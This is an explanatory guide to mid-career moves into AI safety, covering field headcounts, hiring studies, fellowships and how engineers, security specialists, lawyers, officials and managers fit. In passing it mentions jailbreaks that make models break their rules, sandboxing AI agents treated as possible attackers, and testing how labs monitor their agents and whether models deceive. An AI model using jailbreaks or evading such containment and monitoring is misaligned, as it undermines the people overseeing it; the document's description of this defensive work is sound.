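# Moving into AI safety in mid-career

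## Who moves into AI safety in mid-career, and why the field wants them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, either because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. Much of the work is technical research: alignment (getting models to behave as intended), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them), evaluations (testing them for dangerous abilities) and security (guarding them against theft and attack). The rest is policy, law, advocacy and communications, plus the management, finance and recruitment that any organisation needs. Many of the people who now want to do this work already have careers in other fields, such as software engineering, academia, law, the civil service and management. The term "mid-career professional" covers anyone with roughly five or more years of work in another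 field, including people near retirement.

Four kinds of employer hire people for AI safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, have safety and policy teams. Nonprofits do research, run campaigns and train newcomers, usually with a few dozen staff at most. Governments run institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities have research groups, often built around one professor.

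Nobody keeps a register of the field. The fullest recent count, McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025 (two half-time workers count as one), with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's staff from its website. Adding up the entries by employer gives about 110 people at frontier labs, 135 at the three government bodies named above and 185 at universities. Most of the remaining 680 or so work at nonprofits, and some work at small companies.

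Readers objected that the count was too low and, in places, too high. A technical safety researcher in academia pointed out that it misses many people who do safety work without calling it that. The list credits Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks in question. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. McAleese agreed that the total measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. It still seems sound as an order of magnitude. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed from AI companies' staffing that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

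The field is also new. The oldest entries in the count date from 2000 and 2005, but 57 of the 70 technical ones started in 2020 or later, and in 2022 McAleese had found only about 400 people. By that reckoning, no more than about 400 people can now have over four years' experience of AI safety. The field grew out of academic research and effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Both draw heavily on universities, and student groups still bring in many of the newcomers. Organisations have tended to find their managers among their own researchers and former trainees. One senior staff member told interviewers in 2026 that colleagues in AI safety were on average much younger than those in any other sector they had worked in. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the founding dates.

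### The researcher's path

People who want to do research at least have a clear path. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the training organisation BlueDot recommends starting with its own free 30-hour introductory course, and says most people do. Next comes a technical bootcamp such as ARENA, which teaches the machine-learning skills that safety experiments require. Newcomers then look for mentored research, especially a fellowship, which is a fixed-term, usually paid programme of supervised work that often leads to a job.

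The best known of these is MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, according to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026), and about 120, or one in 18, received an offer. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS (2026) invited people from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages. The scoring for summer 2026 nevertheless favoured people who had already done similar research. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 for anyone whose experience was far from the projects they had applied to. An applicant with otherwise full marks but a distant background would have ended up with 80 per cent of the maximum, and small differences in score decide who gets an offer. A research programme has good reason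 to score this way, but it puts career-changers at a disadvantage.

Talent programmes offer far fewer places to people outside research. The field calls people in operations, management, programme and communications work "generalists", although many of them are specialists in their own professions. In April 2026 two organisations that run talent programmes estimated that about 20 research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They found seven programmes for everyone else, with about 300 places in total, covering journalism, policy, communications, student organising and the founding of new organisations. They were launching a programme for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to stress the gap. They wrote that the typical way into a generalist job was to run a strong university group and then hope for an offer, which doesn't help someone in mid-career, such as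 a 45-year-old finance director.

Some routes for experienced people have appeared since. In November, Larkin (2026) added two to the *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*: a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

### Four studies of hiring and moving

Most of what is known about mid-career moves into AI safety comes from conversations with small numbers of people. Four pieces of work supply much of the evidence, and each has its own bias.

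MATS carried out the study with the best access to employers. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and included labs, think tanks, nonprofits, companies, funders and government bodies. The interviews focused more on technical work than on governance, and MATS presents the results as a synthesis of impressions, without statistics. Because MATS trains researchers, it probably knows best the employers who already hire from programmes like its own, and it has an interest in concluding that such programmes matter.

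The second source is a 2026 study of organisations by a small, self-funded team who were trying to move into the field as generalists. They wrote to about 20 organisations, heard back from 12, completed seven interviews (two of them with the same person) and received one written reply. Nearly all the answers came from organisations that do governance work or bring new people into the field, so the study offers little evidence about technical employers. The team began with the idea that generalists needed their own fellowship, and they warned that their position inclined them to see a gap.

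Their second study, later in 2026, was about the people making the move. It draws on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals and seven with leaders of organisations and people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average, and most of them came forward after reading the first study. People who answer a call about a broken hiring system are probably more frustrated than the typical applicant, and those who found a job quickly had little reason to respond. The team also did not separate professionals who had already made the move from those still trying, so the study can't be used to calculate a success rate.

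The last of the four is a literature review from April 2026. Its writer gathered every public document she could find on hiring needs in AI safety over a period of about three years, and added five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. She had been in the field for four months at the time, and asked more experienced people to check the draft. She found almost nothing public on what policy organisations need. Much of the rest came from a few prolific sources, including MATS, so where the review and the MATS study agree, they are only partly independent evidence.

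None of the four drew a random sample or followed applicants over time, so although they are good evidence that certain problems exist, they are poor evidence of how common those problems are.

### Why employers want people who need little supervision

The main reason to recruit experienced people from outside the field is that it has too few supervisors. MATS explains that a new researcher needs someone more experienced to help choose a question, narrow it to a manageable size and notice when the work has gone wrong, and that each senior researcher can do this for only a few people before the quality of the help falls. More funding does not remove this limit, because a grant can pay for five more juniors without producing anyone to guide them, and an organisation that grows too fast overloads its senior researchers. MATS's own fellowship has nearly one mentor for every fellow, which gives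 an idea of how much senior attention the training takes.

An employer with no supervision to spare turns away promising juniors and waits for people who can set their own direction and be useful at once. Hiring mistakes also do more harm, because a recruit who needs a lot of help uses up supervision time that was already short. This is why employers, as MATS heard, rely so heavily on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with the candidate. The shortage also tends to perpetuate itself, because juniors who never get a first job don't become supervisors five years later. The field has 1,100 people, and 2,000 or more fellows are due to finish programmes in 2026, so there is little room for them even if some went through two programmes and are counted twice.

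Some of the larger organisations were exceptions, and told MATS that they had supervisors to spare but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount. The bottleneck is also unlikely to ease as AI takes over more routine work. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years, and to value "research taste" more highly, meaning judgment about which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them.

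Other surveys of employers had similar results. BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications, who most often said they needed people who could own and lead a piece of work and who cared about the risks. Since so few candidates have five years in AI safety, these managers would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. BlueDot concluded that the biggest barrier for such people was unfamiliarity with the field, which its own free course is meant to address. Barnes surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations for *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (2025) and found that chiefs of staff and people with policy experience were among the hardest to hire.

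Employers expect less experience than the word "senior" suggests. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title, such as director or head of department, and 6 per cent were suitable for someone early in their career. Only 11 of the advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four. The pattern was somewhat different on the job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours up to 2024. Most AI jobs there were for people with one to nine years of experience, and fewer were for people with less or more, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. Several of the leaders who answered Barnes thought one to three years of relevant skill and a short course could be enough for jobs outside technical research.

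These sources differ in date and method, and eight organisations is a small sample. Still, both sets of advertisements have few openings for beginners, and neither suggests that employers require decades of experience. A nonprofit of 20 people may give the title "head of operations" to someone who would be a middle manager elsewhere. Employers are short of people who can work independently, an ability that usually comes with experience but does not keep growing with every further year. Someone with 25 years of experience may therefore have more than the job requires, and the employer may not know how to use it.

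### Many applicants, empty posts

Experienced people have heard that the field needs them, and they are applying. The 18 professionals interviewed for the 2026 sequel came from technology, law, government, consulting, healthcare, education and other fields, and some had been working for more than 30 years. They said they feared a catastrophe and wanted to use what they had learned on something that mattered. Having children had made some of them feel more responsible. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Several also mentioned upheaval in government, nonprofits and large technology companies, which had left experienced people looking for work just as AI risk was becoming a public subject.

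One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Yet interviewees on both sides of hiring described positions that stayed open for months, in a field where many people believe that time is short. The shortage of supervision, which explains why a gifted graduate cannot find a job, does not explain these long vacancies, because a manager with 15 years' experience ought to need little supervision.

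Employers disagree about how hard it is to find suitable candidates. The two organisations behind the April 2026 estimate reported that non-research posts often drew hundreds of applications but no more than five candidates who met the core requirements. A hiring manager in the sequel routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. The leader of a small, established research organisation said in the 2026 study of organisations that hiring was no great difficulty, and that the last operations vacancy had gone to someone a contact recommended.

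Part of the disagreement is about what the core requirements are. Besides competence, employers commonly ask for context and mission alignment. Context means knowledge of AI safety's problems, organisations, disagreements and vocabulary. Mission alignment means sharing the organisation's concern about severe risks from AI. A lawyer may have worried about those risks for years without learning the names of the main research programmes. The 2026 study of organisations raised the possibility that hiring managers mistake such a person's lack of context for a lack of concern, in which case some of the people employers say they cannot find have already applied.

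## What software engineers and security specialists bring

Software engineers can tell more easily than most applicants which parts of their experience count, because employers publish long lists of the technical skills they want. Demand is also high. Weronika (2026), a fellow studying how the field recruits, reviewed 3,654 AI safety and security posts listed on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board tagged about 21 per cent of them as software engineering and 19 per cent as information security. The UK AI Security Institute had 71 of the 91 public-sector posts tagged as software engineering.

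These posts cover several different kinds of work, and an experienced newcomer is ready for some of them much sooner than for others.

### Evaluation infrastructure

To evaluate a model, researchers give it tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can do little damage, and record what it does. Testing every important new model means running thousands of sandboxes at once, storing the results and controlling who can see them, which is mostly ordinary cloud engineering.

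METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, advertised in March for an engineer to run the cloud systems behind its evaluations (METR, 2026). The job required eight years' work with cloud infrastructure, plus Python, Linux administration and some standard deployment tools. "Familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" was listed only as nice to have, as was knowing more about language models than the average engineer. *Software Engineer*, an advertisement from the UK's AI Security Institute in mid-2026, invited applicants at every level from junior to staff, the rank above senior. Its eight selection criteria include production code, Python, teamwork and communication, and none concerns AI.

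Newcomers have to learn how an evaluation can go wrong even when every server is working. If a lab changes the interface to its model and some of the model's commands silently fail, the model will look less capable than it is. The institute's engineers trace such faults. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role, open in August 2026, requires applicants to be able to spot bugs in transcripts, the records of what a model did. An engineer who has debugged from logs for years has a head start. In March METR also wanted people on this team to know how frontier machine-learning projects succeed and fail, but by August it treated an understanding of research as a bonus.

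### Experiment code

Researchers need code to answer a question, and they may throw it away a week later. For example, Anthropic's advertisement for research engineers on its Alignment Science team says they run experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and build tools to measure how well new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) work. Anthropic accepts significant software engineering experience as an alternative to machine learning experience. But it also wants some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety work, and most software engineers have neither.

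The requirements were stricter for a post, apparently at the UK institute, on a red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* required only one year of professional Python, but also at least one substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment using frontier language models. A recent graduate with such a project may therefore qualify for the post when an engineer with 15 years' experience but no such project would not.

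Much of what such an engineer lacks is experimental method, such as knowing which comparison would show that an effect is real, how many runs it takes, and when to give up on an idea. The engineer also has to unlearn the habit of building all code to last. Employers told MATS that they wanted people who could adjust their code to how long it had to last, but a careful engineer may spend two weeks building a robust system for a question that a rough script could have settled in an afternoon. Some engineers retrain fully as researchers, but a single completed project would meet the formal requirement here.

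### Production work at the labs

Frontier labs separate safety research from production, according to MATS. Researchers try out ideas, and production engineers build the successful ones into the models that customers use. Production work is full of trade-offs, because a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. MATS concluded that people cannot study this work outside the labs, and that it takes senior engineering skills that develop over years in industry. An outsider may well have those skills but not know the lab's systems. Labs fill production safety posts largely with their existing engineers, who have both.

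An engineer could join a lab in an ordinary role and transfer to safety work later. Engineers who are worried about the technology would be helping to build it until they transferred, and MATS did not count how many people manage the transfer.

Work on the systems that run models is easier to get into at some organisations than at others. The AI Security Institute hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download, for its own tests, and a new software engineer there might add support for another type of model. Experience with model-serving software or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) helps an application but is not required. Someone who has run large web services already understands load, failures and deployment, but would have to learn how to allocate scarce graphics processors and how to check that a model still behaves properly after a change to the software that runs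 it.

Product safeguards also seem more open to outsiders than the MATS finding would suggest. Many of these systems monitor how people use the model and don't change the model itself. In January 2026, Anthropic wanted at least five to ten years of software engineering experience for its *Software Engineer, Safeguards* role, preferably on spam, fraud or other abuse, and treated knowledge of jailbreaks as a plus. An engineer from a bank's fraud team has probably built detectors, automatic blocks and queues for human reviewers, and knows that fraudsters change tactics once a block works. By July the same vacancy had become Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), so the company may have raised its requirements. A newer team that develops experimental safeguards also wanted software engineers to turn its prototypes into reliable products, according to Anthropic's *[Pipeline]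 Software Engineer, Safeguards Labs*.

In all this work, established engineers have an advantage over the fellows that programmes like MATS train. Employers told MATS that technical candidates needed to get better at navigating large production codebases, understanding existing infrastructure quickly and coordinating across teams. Someone who has spent ten years at a large software company has already practised these skills. Some employers suggested giving fellows a shared codebase so they could practise too.

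### How AI-written code changes the value of experience

Most of these engineers learned their trade by writing code themselves, but engineers at the labs now do little of that. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, according to *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, June 2026), and over 90 per cent in September, according to *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (TecStudio, 2026). Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

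MATS thinks AI coding tools may make experience more valuable. Its interviewees reported that senior engineers get far more out of these tools than juniors do, because they notice poor designs and tell the tool how to improve them. Juniors tend to accept what the tool produces, which leaves tangled code that someone has to rewrite. These impressions date from late 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since then.

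Some better evidence comes from the company that makes one of the tools. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, which fits what the hiring managers said, although more work is not necessarily better work. But people from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, and the benefit came from knowing the subject, which need not be software. An epidemiologist who has never worked as an engineer might direct an agent very well in modelling an epidemic.

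Engineers' fluency in particular languages and frameworks has already lost much of its value. Their judgment has held up better, but AI is improving at that too. In an Anthropic experiment described by The Next Web, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Code review is changing too. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the team claims that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. Senior engineers used to be valuable partly because they had that picture. Engineers who no longer write code may also get worse at judging it over time. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and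 found both hope and concern about how their work was changing.

For now, people still do some work that AI tools do not. TecStudio reported a 45-fold rise in productivity at Anthropic, measured by how much code engineers contribute. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not believe in August that AI had even doubled the speed of its research. If so much more code has less than doubled the pace of research, something other than writing code must be limiting it. The limits are probably deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and checking results. Experience helps with deciding what to build and checking results.

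The claim about seniority looks right for 2026, at least for people who can judge designs and results, but it may not hold for long. The Next Web reported METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. An engineer whose main asset is judgment therefore has a good reason to apply now rather than after two years of preparation.

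### Security

The labs are looking for many security specialists. Of the 645 posts Weronika counted at six AI companies, 49 per cent were tagged information security, 39 per cent software engineering and 37 per cent research. A fifth had both the security and software tags, so many of these jobs involve building things as well as auditing them. Anthropic had 253 of the posts, but its proportions were similar to those of the whole group.

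The figures leave out the many posts that employers fill without advertising, and 80,000 Hours has warned that this is especially common for senior posts. Some vacancies may also have appeared on the board more than once. A large number of vacancies does not prove that employers struggle to fill them. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) listed the kinds of people whom AI safety employers found hardest to hire, and it included neither software engineers nor security specialists. However, the organisers of Lateral Workshop, a weekend programme for experienced professionals, named cybersecurity among the kinds of knowledge that the field does not supply well. They also thought that many specialised technical skills were less useful in AI safety than the people who had them expected, so security looks like an exception.

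Security skills transfer well because attackers use much the same methods against an AI company as against a bank. A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief would try to get at them through stolen passwords, careless cloud permissions or tampered software, all problems that security specialists already know. Applicants for Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026, updated in August) need eight years of software engineering and deep knowledge of identity systems, cryptography and the handling of secrets, but no background in machine learning. *Cybersecurity Engineer*, an advertisement for a job in Whitehall that also appears to come from the UK institute, includes among its examples of suitable people a penetration tester with a year's experience and someone who builds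 exercises for a security training company.

Software engineers and security specialists more often have to adjust to the mission and culture than to the technology. When METR advertised for a chief information security officer, it listed mission alignment as a required "skill" and wanted someone still willing to read an access policy or investigate an incident personally. The AI Security Institute told applicants for its security engineering team that it would rather help researchers work safely than act as a gatekeeper. Someone from a bank, where the security department can refuse a request, might find that harder to get used to than the technology.

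AI is also changing the work. Anthropic reported in an advertisement with a January 2026 deadline that Claude could beat human teams in some cybersecurity competitions, and models have improved considerably since. Defenders use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer*, from June, describes work that includes testing AI tools that find vulnerabilities, write patches and detect unusual behaviour, and finding out whether researchers can still do their jobs under extreme isolation. Experience of classified networks or financial trading systems is an advantage.

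Security staff now also have to contain AI agents. METR runs agents for days at a time, some of them early versions of unreleased models, and they execute code that no one has vetted. In October 2026 it was advertising for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* with seven years' experience to build barriers around these agents and manage permissions for both agents and people. The technical knowledge is familiar, but the engineer has to treat a program that is supposed to be inside the system as a possible attacker. METR has also begun to place researchers inside frontier labs to investigate incidents and test how well the labs monitor their own agents, according to its listing for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*.

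All this probably favours people who design defences or investigate incidents over those who mainly search for routine flaws, which AI tools can increasingly find. Weronika's count ends in March 2026, too early to show whether hiring has shifted that way.

### One engineer's CV against one advertisement

The CV below is invented, but its contents are ordinary for a mid-career platform engineer. The advertisement is the one METR published for a cloud engineer in March 2026.

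| Line on the CV | What METR wanted | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Staff platform engineer, payments company, 2017–2026 | At least eight years with cloud infrastructure (required) | Fits, if the work was in the cloud from the start. The CV should make that clear. |
| Moved 140 services to Kubernetes on Amazon's cloud | Expertise in Amazon's cloud, especially complicated access permissions (required) | Fits in part. The applicant must have set permissions, but does not mention it. |
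| Deployed everything with Terraform and GitHub Actions | Experience with tools of both kinds (required) | Fits fully, and meets two requirements. |
| Java and Go, some Python | Python development (required) | The weakest line. |
| Managed a team of nine | No equivalent | Adds little, and may raise a doubt. |
| Led the company's SOC 2 security audit | Knowledge of compliance rules such as SOC 2 (nice to have) | Fits fully. |
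| Systems administrator, university physics department, 2011–2017 | Linux administration (required); a background in supporting researchers (nice to have) | Fits both. Many applicants would have cut this line because it is old. |
| BlueDot's introductory course, 2026 | Familiarity with AI safety (nice to have) | Probably enough for this job. |

METR listed seven required qualifications. This CV clearly meets four of them, partly shows the Amazon expertise and shows little Python. It leaves out the seventh, managing the online services and identity systems that staff use to log in. A platform engineer at a payments company has very likely done some of that, so adding a line about it might be enough.

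METR may wonder whether someone who has led nine people wants a job that includes setting up accounts for new staff and being their first contact for technical problems. The applicant could say in the application that they do. Leadership posts are not an obvious alternative, because only 2.9 per cent of the 349 that Weronika counted had the software engineering tag.

Rewording the CV won't make up for a lack of recent Python experience, and the hiring process described in METR's *Careers* can include a coding test. A sensible remedy would be to write a small evaluation in Inspect, the UK institute's free evaluation software, which METR also uses. This would give the applicant recent Python experience, some practical knowledge of language models and a piece of work to show. The applicant could apply to METR before finishing it, since METR encourages people to apply even if they don't seem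 a perfect fit. Even with a small evaluation added, the same CV would not meet the first essential requirement for the red-team post, a substantial research project on frontier models.

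## What lawyers, civil servants and managers bring

Lawyers, civil servants and managers mostly know how particular institutions work, such as a court, a ministry or a charity. This knowledge is harder to list on a CV than the tools a platform engineer has used. Employers in AI safety disagree about how valuable it is. They also disagree about how much people from these professions need to know about AI safety before starting, which varies a lot from job to job.

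### Legal research and litigation

Several areas of law are relevant to AI risk. Liability law determines who pays when a system does harm, so it affects how careful developers are. Regulation imposes duties in advance, such as reporting incidents. Corporate governance law determines whose interests a company's directors must serve, which has mattered for OpenAI because it started as a charity. Contracts set terms such as what an outside evaluator may see of an unreleased model.

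Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, came to AI liability from climate policy, and AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) still introduced him as mainly a climate scholar. In Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, he recalled knowing about AI risk for several years without seeing a role for himself. He then spent a summer on a fellowship that paired researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. He learned the technical side quickly and noticed that people without legal training were discussing AI liability while ignoring tort law, the existing law on civil wrongs such as negligence. Once he understood the risk, he found it fairly easy to explain how courts would probably treat harm from AI and which doctrines they could change.

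Weil set out his proposal at Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Developers would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they were not careless. They would need more insurance as their models became more dangerous. Courts would award punitive damages to address risks that nobody can insure, since ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that leaves no one alive to sue. Much of the reasoning carries over from climate policy, where the central problem is also to make those who create a risk bear its cost.

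Weil was already an academic and stayed at his university. For practising lawyers who want to do legal research, the main specialist employer is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that advises governments, international organisations and companies. It advertised for research fellows until January 2026. Fellows write papers and policy reports, analyse legislation and answer legal questions from governments. Applicants needed a legal background and a record of publications, reports or other impressive results. A practising lawyer has to learn a different kind of work to do this. A fellow often has to choose the question, which a solicitor usually gets from a client, and explain why the answer matters. Fellows also have to state how uncertain their conclusions are rather than argue one side as an advocate does.

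LawAI was willing to pay above its normal range for exceptional candidates, such as people who had spent more than a decade working in federal agencies, advising Congress on technology, doing academic work on administrative law or drafting model legislation. It did not mention long experience in commercial practice. According to LawAI's *Aaron Schapiro*, one of its summer research fellows had been a partner at a large law firm and general counsel of three technology companies. LawAI describes its ten-week seasonal fellowships as a way into the field, so a very senior commercial lawyer may start on the same short contract as someone much younger. Other lawyers go into managing research. LawAI's *Janna Tay* describes a research manager who used to advise on technology and corporate matters at a large firm. Her work already included AI governance, so she had less to learn than most corporate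 lawyers would.

Some legal research requires hardly any knowledge of AI. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a policy nonprofit, wanted a Director of Legal Research to study the laws on emergency preparedness and civil defence. The job did not necessarily require technical knowledge or AI policy experience, because it was about what the government could still do if AI governance had already failed. A specialist in public health emergencies might be better prepared for it than a technology lawyer.

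In *What lawyers can do for AI safety* (2026), Martin Radzaj, a barrister with over a decade in litigation and human rights, says litigators are used to looking for ambiguity, testing evidence, getting through long and complicated material, and preparing for an opponent who will attack every point. He is considering whether people who evaluate AI models could borrow from the courtroom, for example by cross-examining a model or setting a standard of proof for the results. As a newcomer, he has struggled most with the amount of information about AI and with working out which of it matters. He also thinks the field now lacks political will more than research, and that lawyers know how to build political will. He is trying to recruit lawyers, which gives him a reason to think this, but the tasks he describes are real.

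Tyler Whitmer is the clearest example of a litigator who moved into AI safety. He spent over 15 years at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, where he became a partner, and quit after deciding during the pandemic that he wanted more meaningful work. According to his profile on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, he took some time off and then became general counsel of Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity in the effective altruism movement. The charity needed a lawyer after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. The job was meant to be short and part-time, but it took up a full year. Whitmer left in December 2023 and founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which uses litigation to reduce catastrophic risks.

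Whitmer's work at LASST is close to what he did before. According to a speaker's biography from the Berkman Klein Center (2026), he co-wrote open letters to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's restructuring, and the letters helped win major concessions. He also wrote an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case, in one of the first lawsuits about AI agents. LASST gives free legal advice to people who expose safety problems at AI companies and pays their legal costs, according to AIWI's *LASST*. Whitmer did not retrain as a researcher, but he spent a year doing ordinary legal work for people close to the field before starting his own organisation.

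### In-house counsel

In-house lawyers, who work for a single organisation, do mostly the same work at a nonprofit as they would anywhere else. MATS's *General Counsel* (2026) covers grant agreements, charity law, employment in the US and UK, data privacy and visas. MATS asked for five to seven years' relevant experience and membership of the California bar. It called an interest in AI safety or nonprofit research a strong plus, "though not required".

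METR was recruiting its first general counsel at about the same time and had stricter requirements. Its *General Counsel* listing called for at least ten years' experience and a working knowledge of how frontier labs operate. METR's lawyer will lead negotiations with labs over agreements to evaluate their models, and someone who doesn't know what evaluators need could concede something important. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, particularly needed expertise in US nonprofit law, according to its *General Counsel* listing, but also wanted someone who shared its mission. Applicants can therefore learn little from the job title about how much knowledge of the field each role requires.

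General counsel posts are scarce because a small nonprofit needs one lawyer at most. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted only a part-time one, according to *Fractional General Counsel* (2026). But MATS, METR and FAR.AI were all looking for their first general counsel within a few months of each other, so more nonprofits may now be becoming large enough to need one.

Labs employ more specialised lawyers. Anthropic's *Frontier Counsel* post required eight years' experience of copyright, privacy and data law, mainly to advise on the data used to train the company's models. The lawyer might also help the alignment and red-teaming researchers with vendors, outside collaborations and publications. In August 2026 Anthropic was also advertising for a safety and security counsel, preferably with four to eight years' experience or more, to write escalation procedures and crisis plans.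 Someone who had handled content moderation or user safety for a social network would have done similar work. For a post on AI regulation, Anthropic wanted a lawyer who had taken a new law from a first reading to a documented compliance position, which many people at banks and drug companies do.

A lab's lawyer owes the lab loyalty and confidentiality. A lawyer who thinks the lab is taking too much risk can advise against it but usually cannot argue the point in public, as a researcher at LawAI or a litigator at LASST could. This is a drawback of in-house posts for lawyers who want to change what companies must do, and not only help one company comply.

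Experience in corporate "AI governance" also differs from AI safety context, although the two look alike on a CV. Katalina Hernández writes in *Musings from a lawyer turned AI safety researcher* that companies mostly leave AI risk to their privacy, legal and compliance staff. Few of them have come across the ideas of AI safety, and many may think the term means a security test of ChatGPT. Their knowledge of how to get a large organisation to follow a rule is valuable, but they may never have considered what happens if a model itself works against its users.

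### Civil servants

Former officials know things that the field finds hard to teach. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs did not understand how government works, including which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch and how a policy gets made. People can learn some of this by reading, but the employers thought that much of the rest was tacit, such as knowing when to raise an issue, how to work with both parties and how to get a decision through a bureaucracy. People learn this by working in government with someone experienced. Some people therefore suggested to MATS that training programmes should place their fellows in congressional offices and agencies.

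Suppose a think tank wants AI companies to report serious incidents. Someone has to find out which agency already has the power to demand reports, whether it has the staff to read them, and which committee sets its budget and when. An official who has taken a rule through an agency knows most of this or knows whom to ask. A researcher without that experience may write an excellent proposal and send it to an agency that cannot act on it.

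Officials are also practised at writing short memos for busy non-experts, settling for part of what they want, and working with people who disagree with them. MATS's interviewees said these skills separated successful policy candidates from equally good analysts who struggled. There is less evidence for this than there is for engineers.

Not everyone in the field values political experience so highly. According to the April 2026 literature review, a grantmaker in AI governance said that years of advocacy teach people less than one would expect. Feedback in policy work is weak and slow, so advocates seldom find out whether they changed a law or whether the law made anyone safer. Experienced advocates often disagree about what helped. The grantmaker entered the profession young, and so had an interest in playing down experience, but the argument has some merit. It applies mainly to judging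 which policies are good. Officials learn much sooner whether a minister will read a memo or a department has the power to act.

This knowledge is also specific to a place. A British official who understands the Treasury has much less to offer in Washington, and many jobs there require US citizenship or a security clearance. Some posts also require a degree in law or policy. Officials can sometimes work on AI safety without leaving government. In March 2026, New York State's Department of Financial Services was looking for a deputy director with at least ten years' experience to work on AI safety.

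In 2018 Séb Krier, a lawyer, became head of regulation at the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, where he led a review of AI in the public sector. He later moved to the policy development and strategy team at Google DeepMind, according to *Meet our project leads!*. Because he had worked on AI as an official, he brought knowledge of both AI and government. An official from transport or taxation would have to learn about AI some other way.

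Officials may also meet prejudice. A public health specialist with a career of more than 20 years, most of it in US federal, state and local government, reported that several people in AI safety had said former government employees were a poor fit because they were too rigid and rule-bound. The specialist replied that this may be true of some offices but not of public health, where staff often face completely new problems and have to act without enough information or resources. When asked, the specialist said people had raised the objection in general conversations about changing career and about specific projects, rather than in connection with a particular kind of job.

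This is only one person's experience, but more officials may soon hear the same thing. Two people with over 25 years' experience, one in government and the other in international policy, told the same team that many of their colleagues were thinking of moving into AI safety. An applicant can best answer the objection by describing a decision they made in an emergency, what they did not know at the time and how it turned out. Some employers also hire former officials for work unrelated to policy. Joping Chai manages people and operations at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. Chai had worked in Singapore's Public Service Division, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, but also for a consultancy and a large technology company, so it is unclear how much the government experience counted.

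### Managers and operations staff

Managers are useful to AI safety organisations partly because many of these organisations have never had a professional manager. In the 2026 study of organisations, one participant described operations staff who had no background in operations and whose work others had to correct. Another had seen researchers become managers out of a sense of duty. Nobody at one six-year-old organisation had written down how it made decisions, so a newcomer had to track down former staff to find out. An experienced manager would know how to fix such problems.

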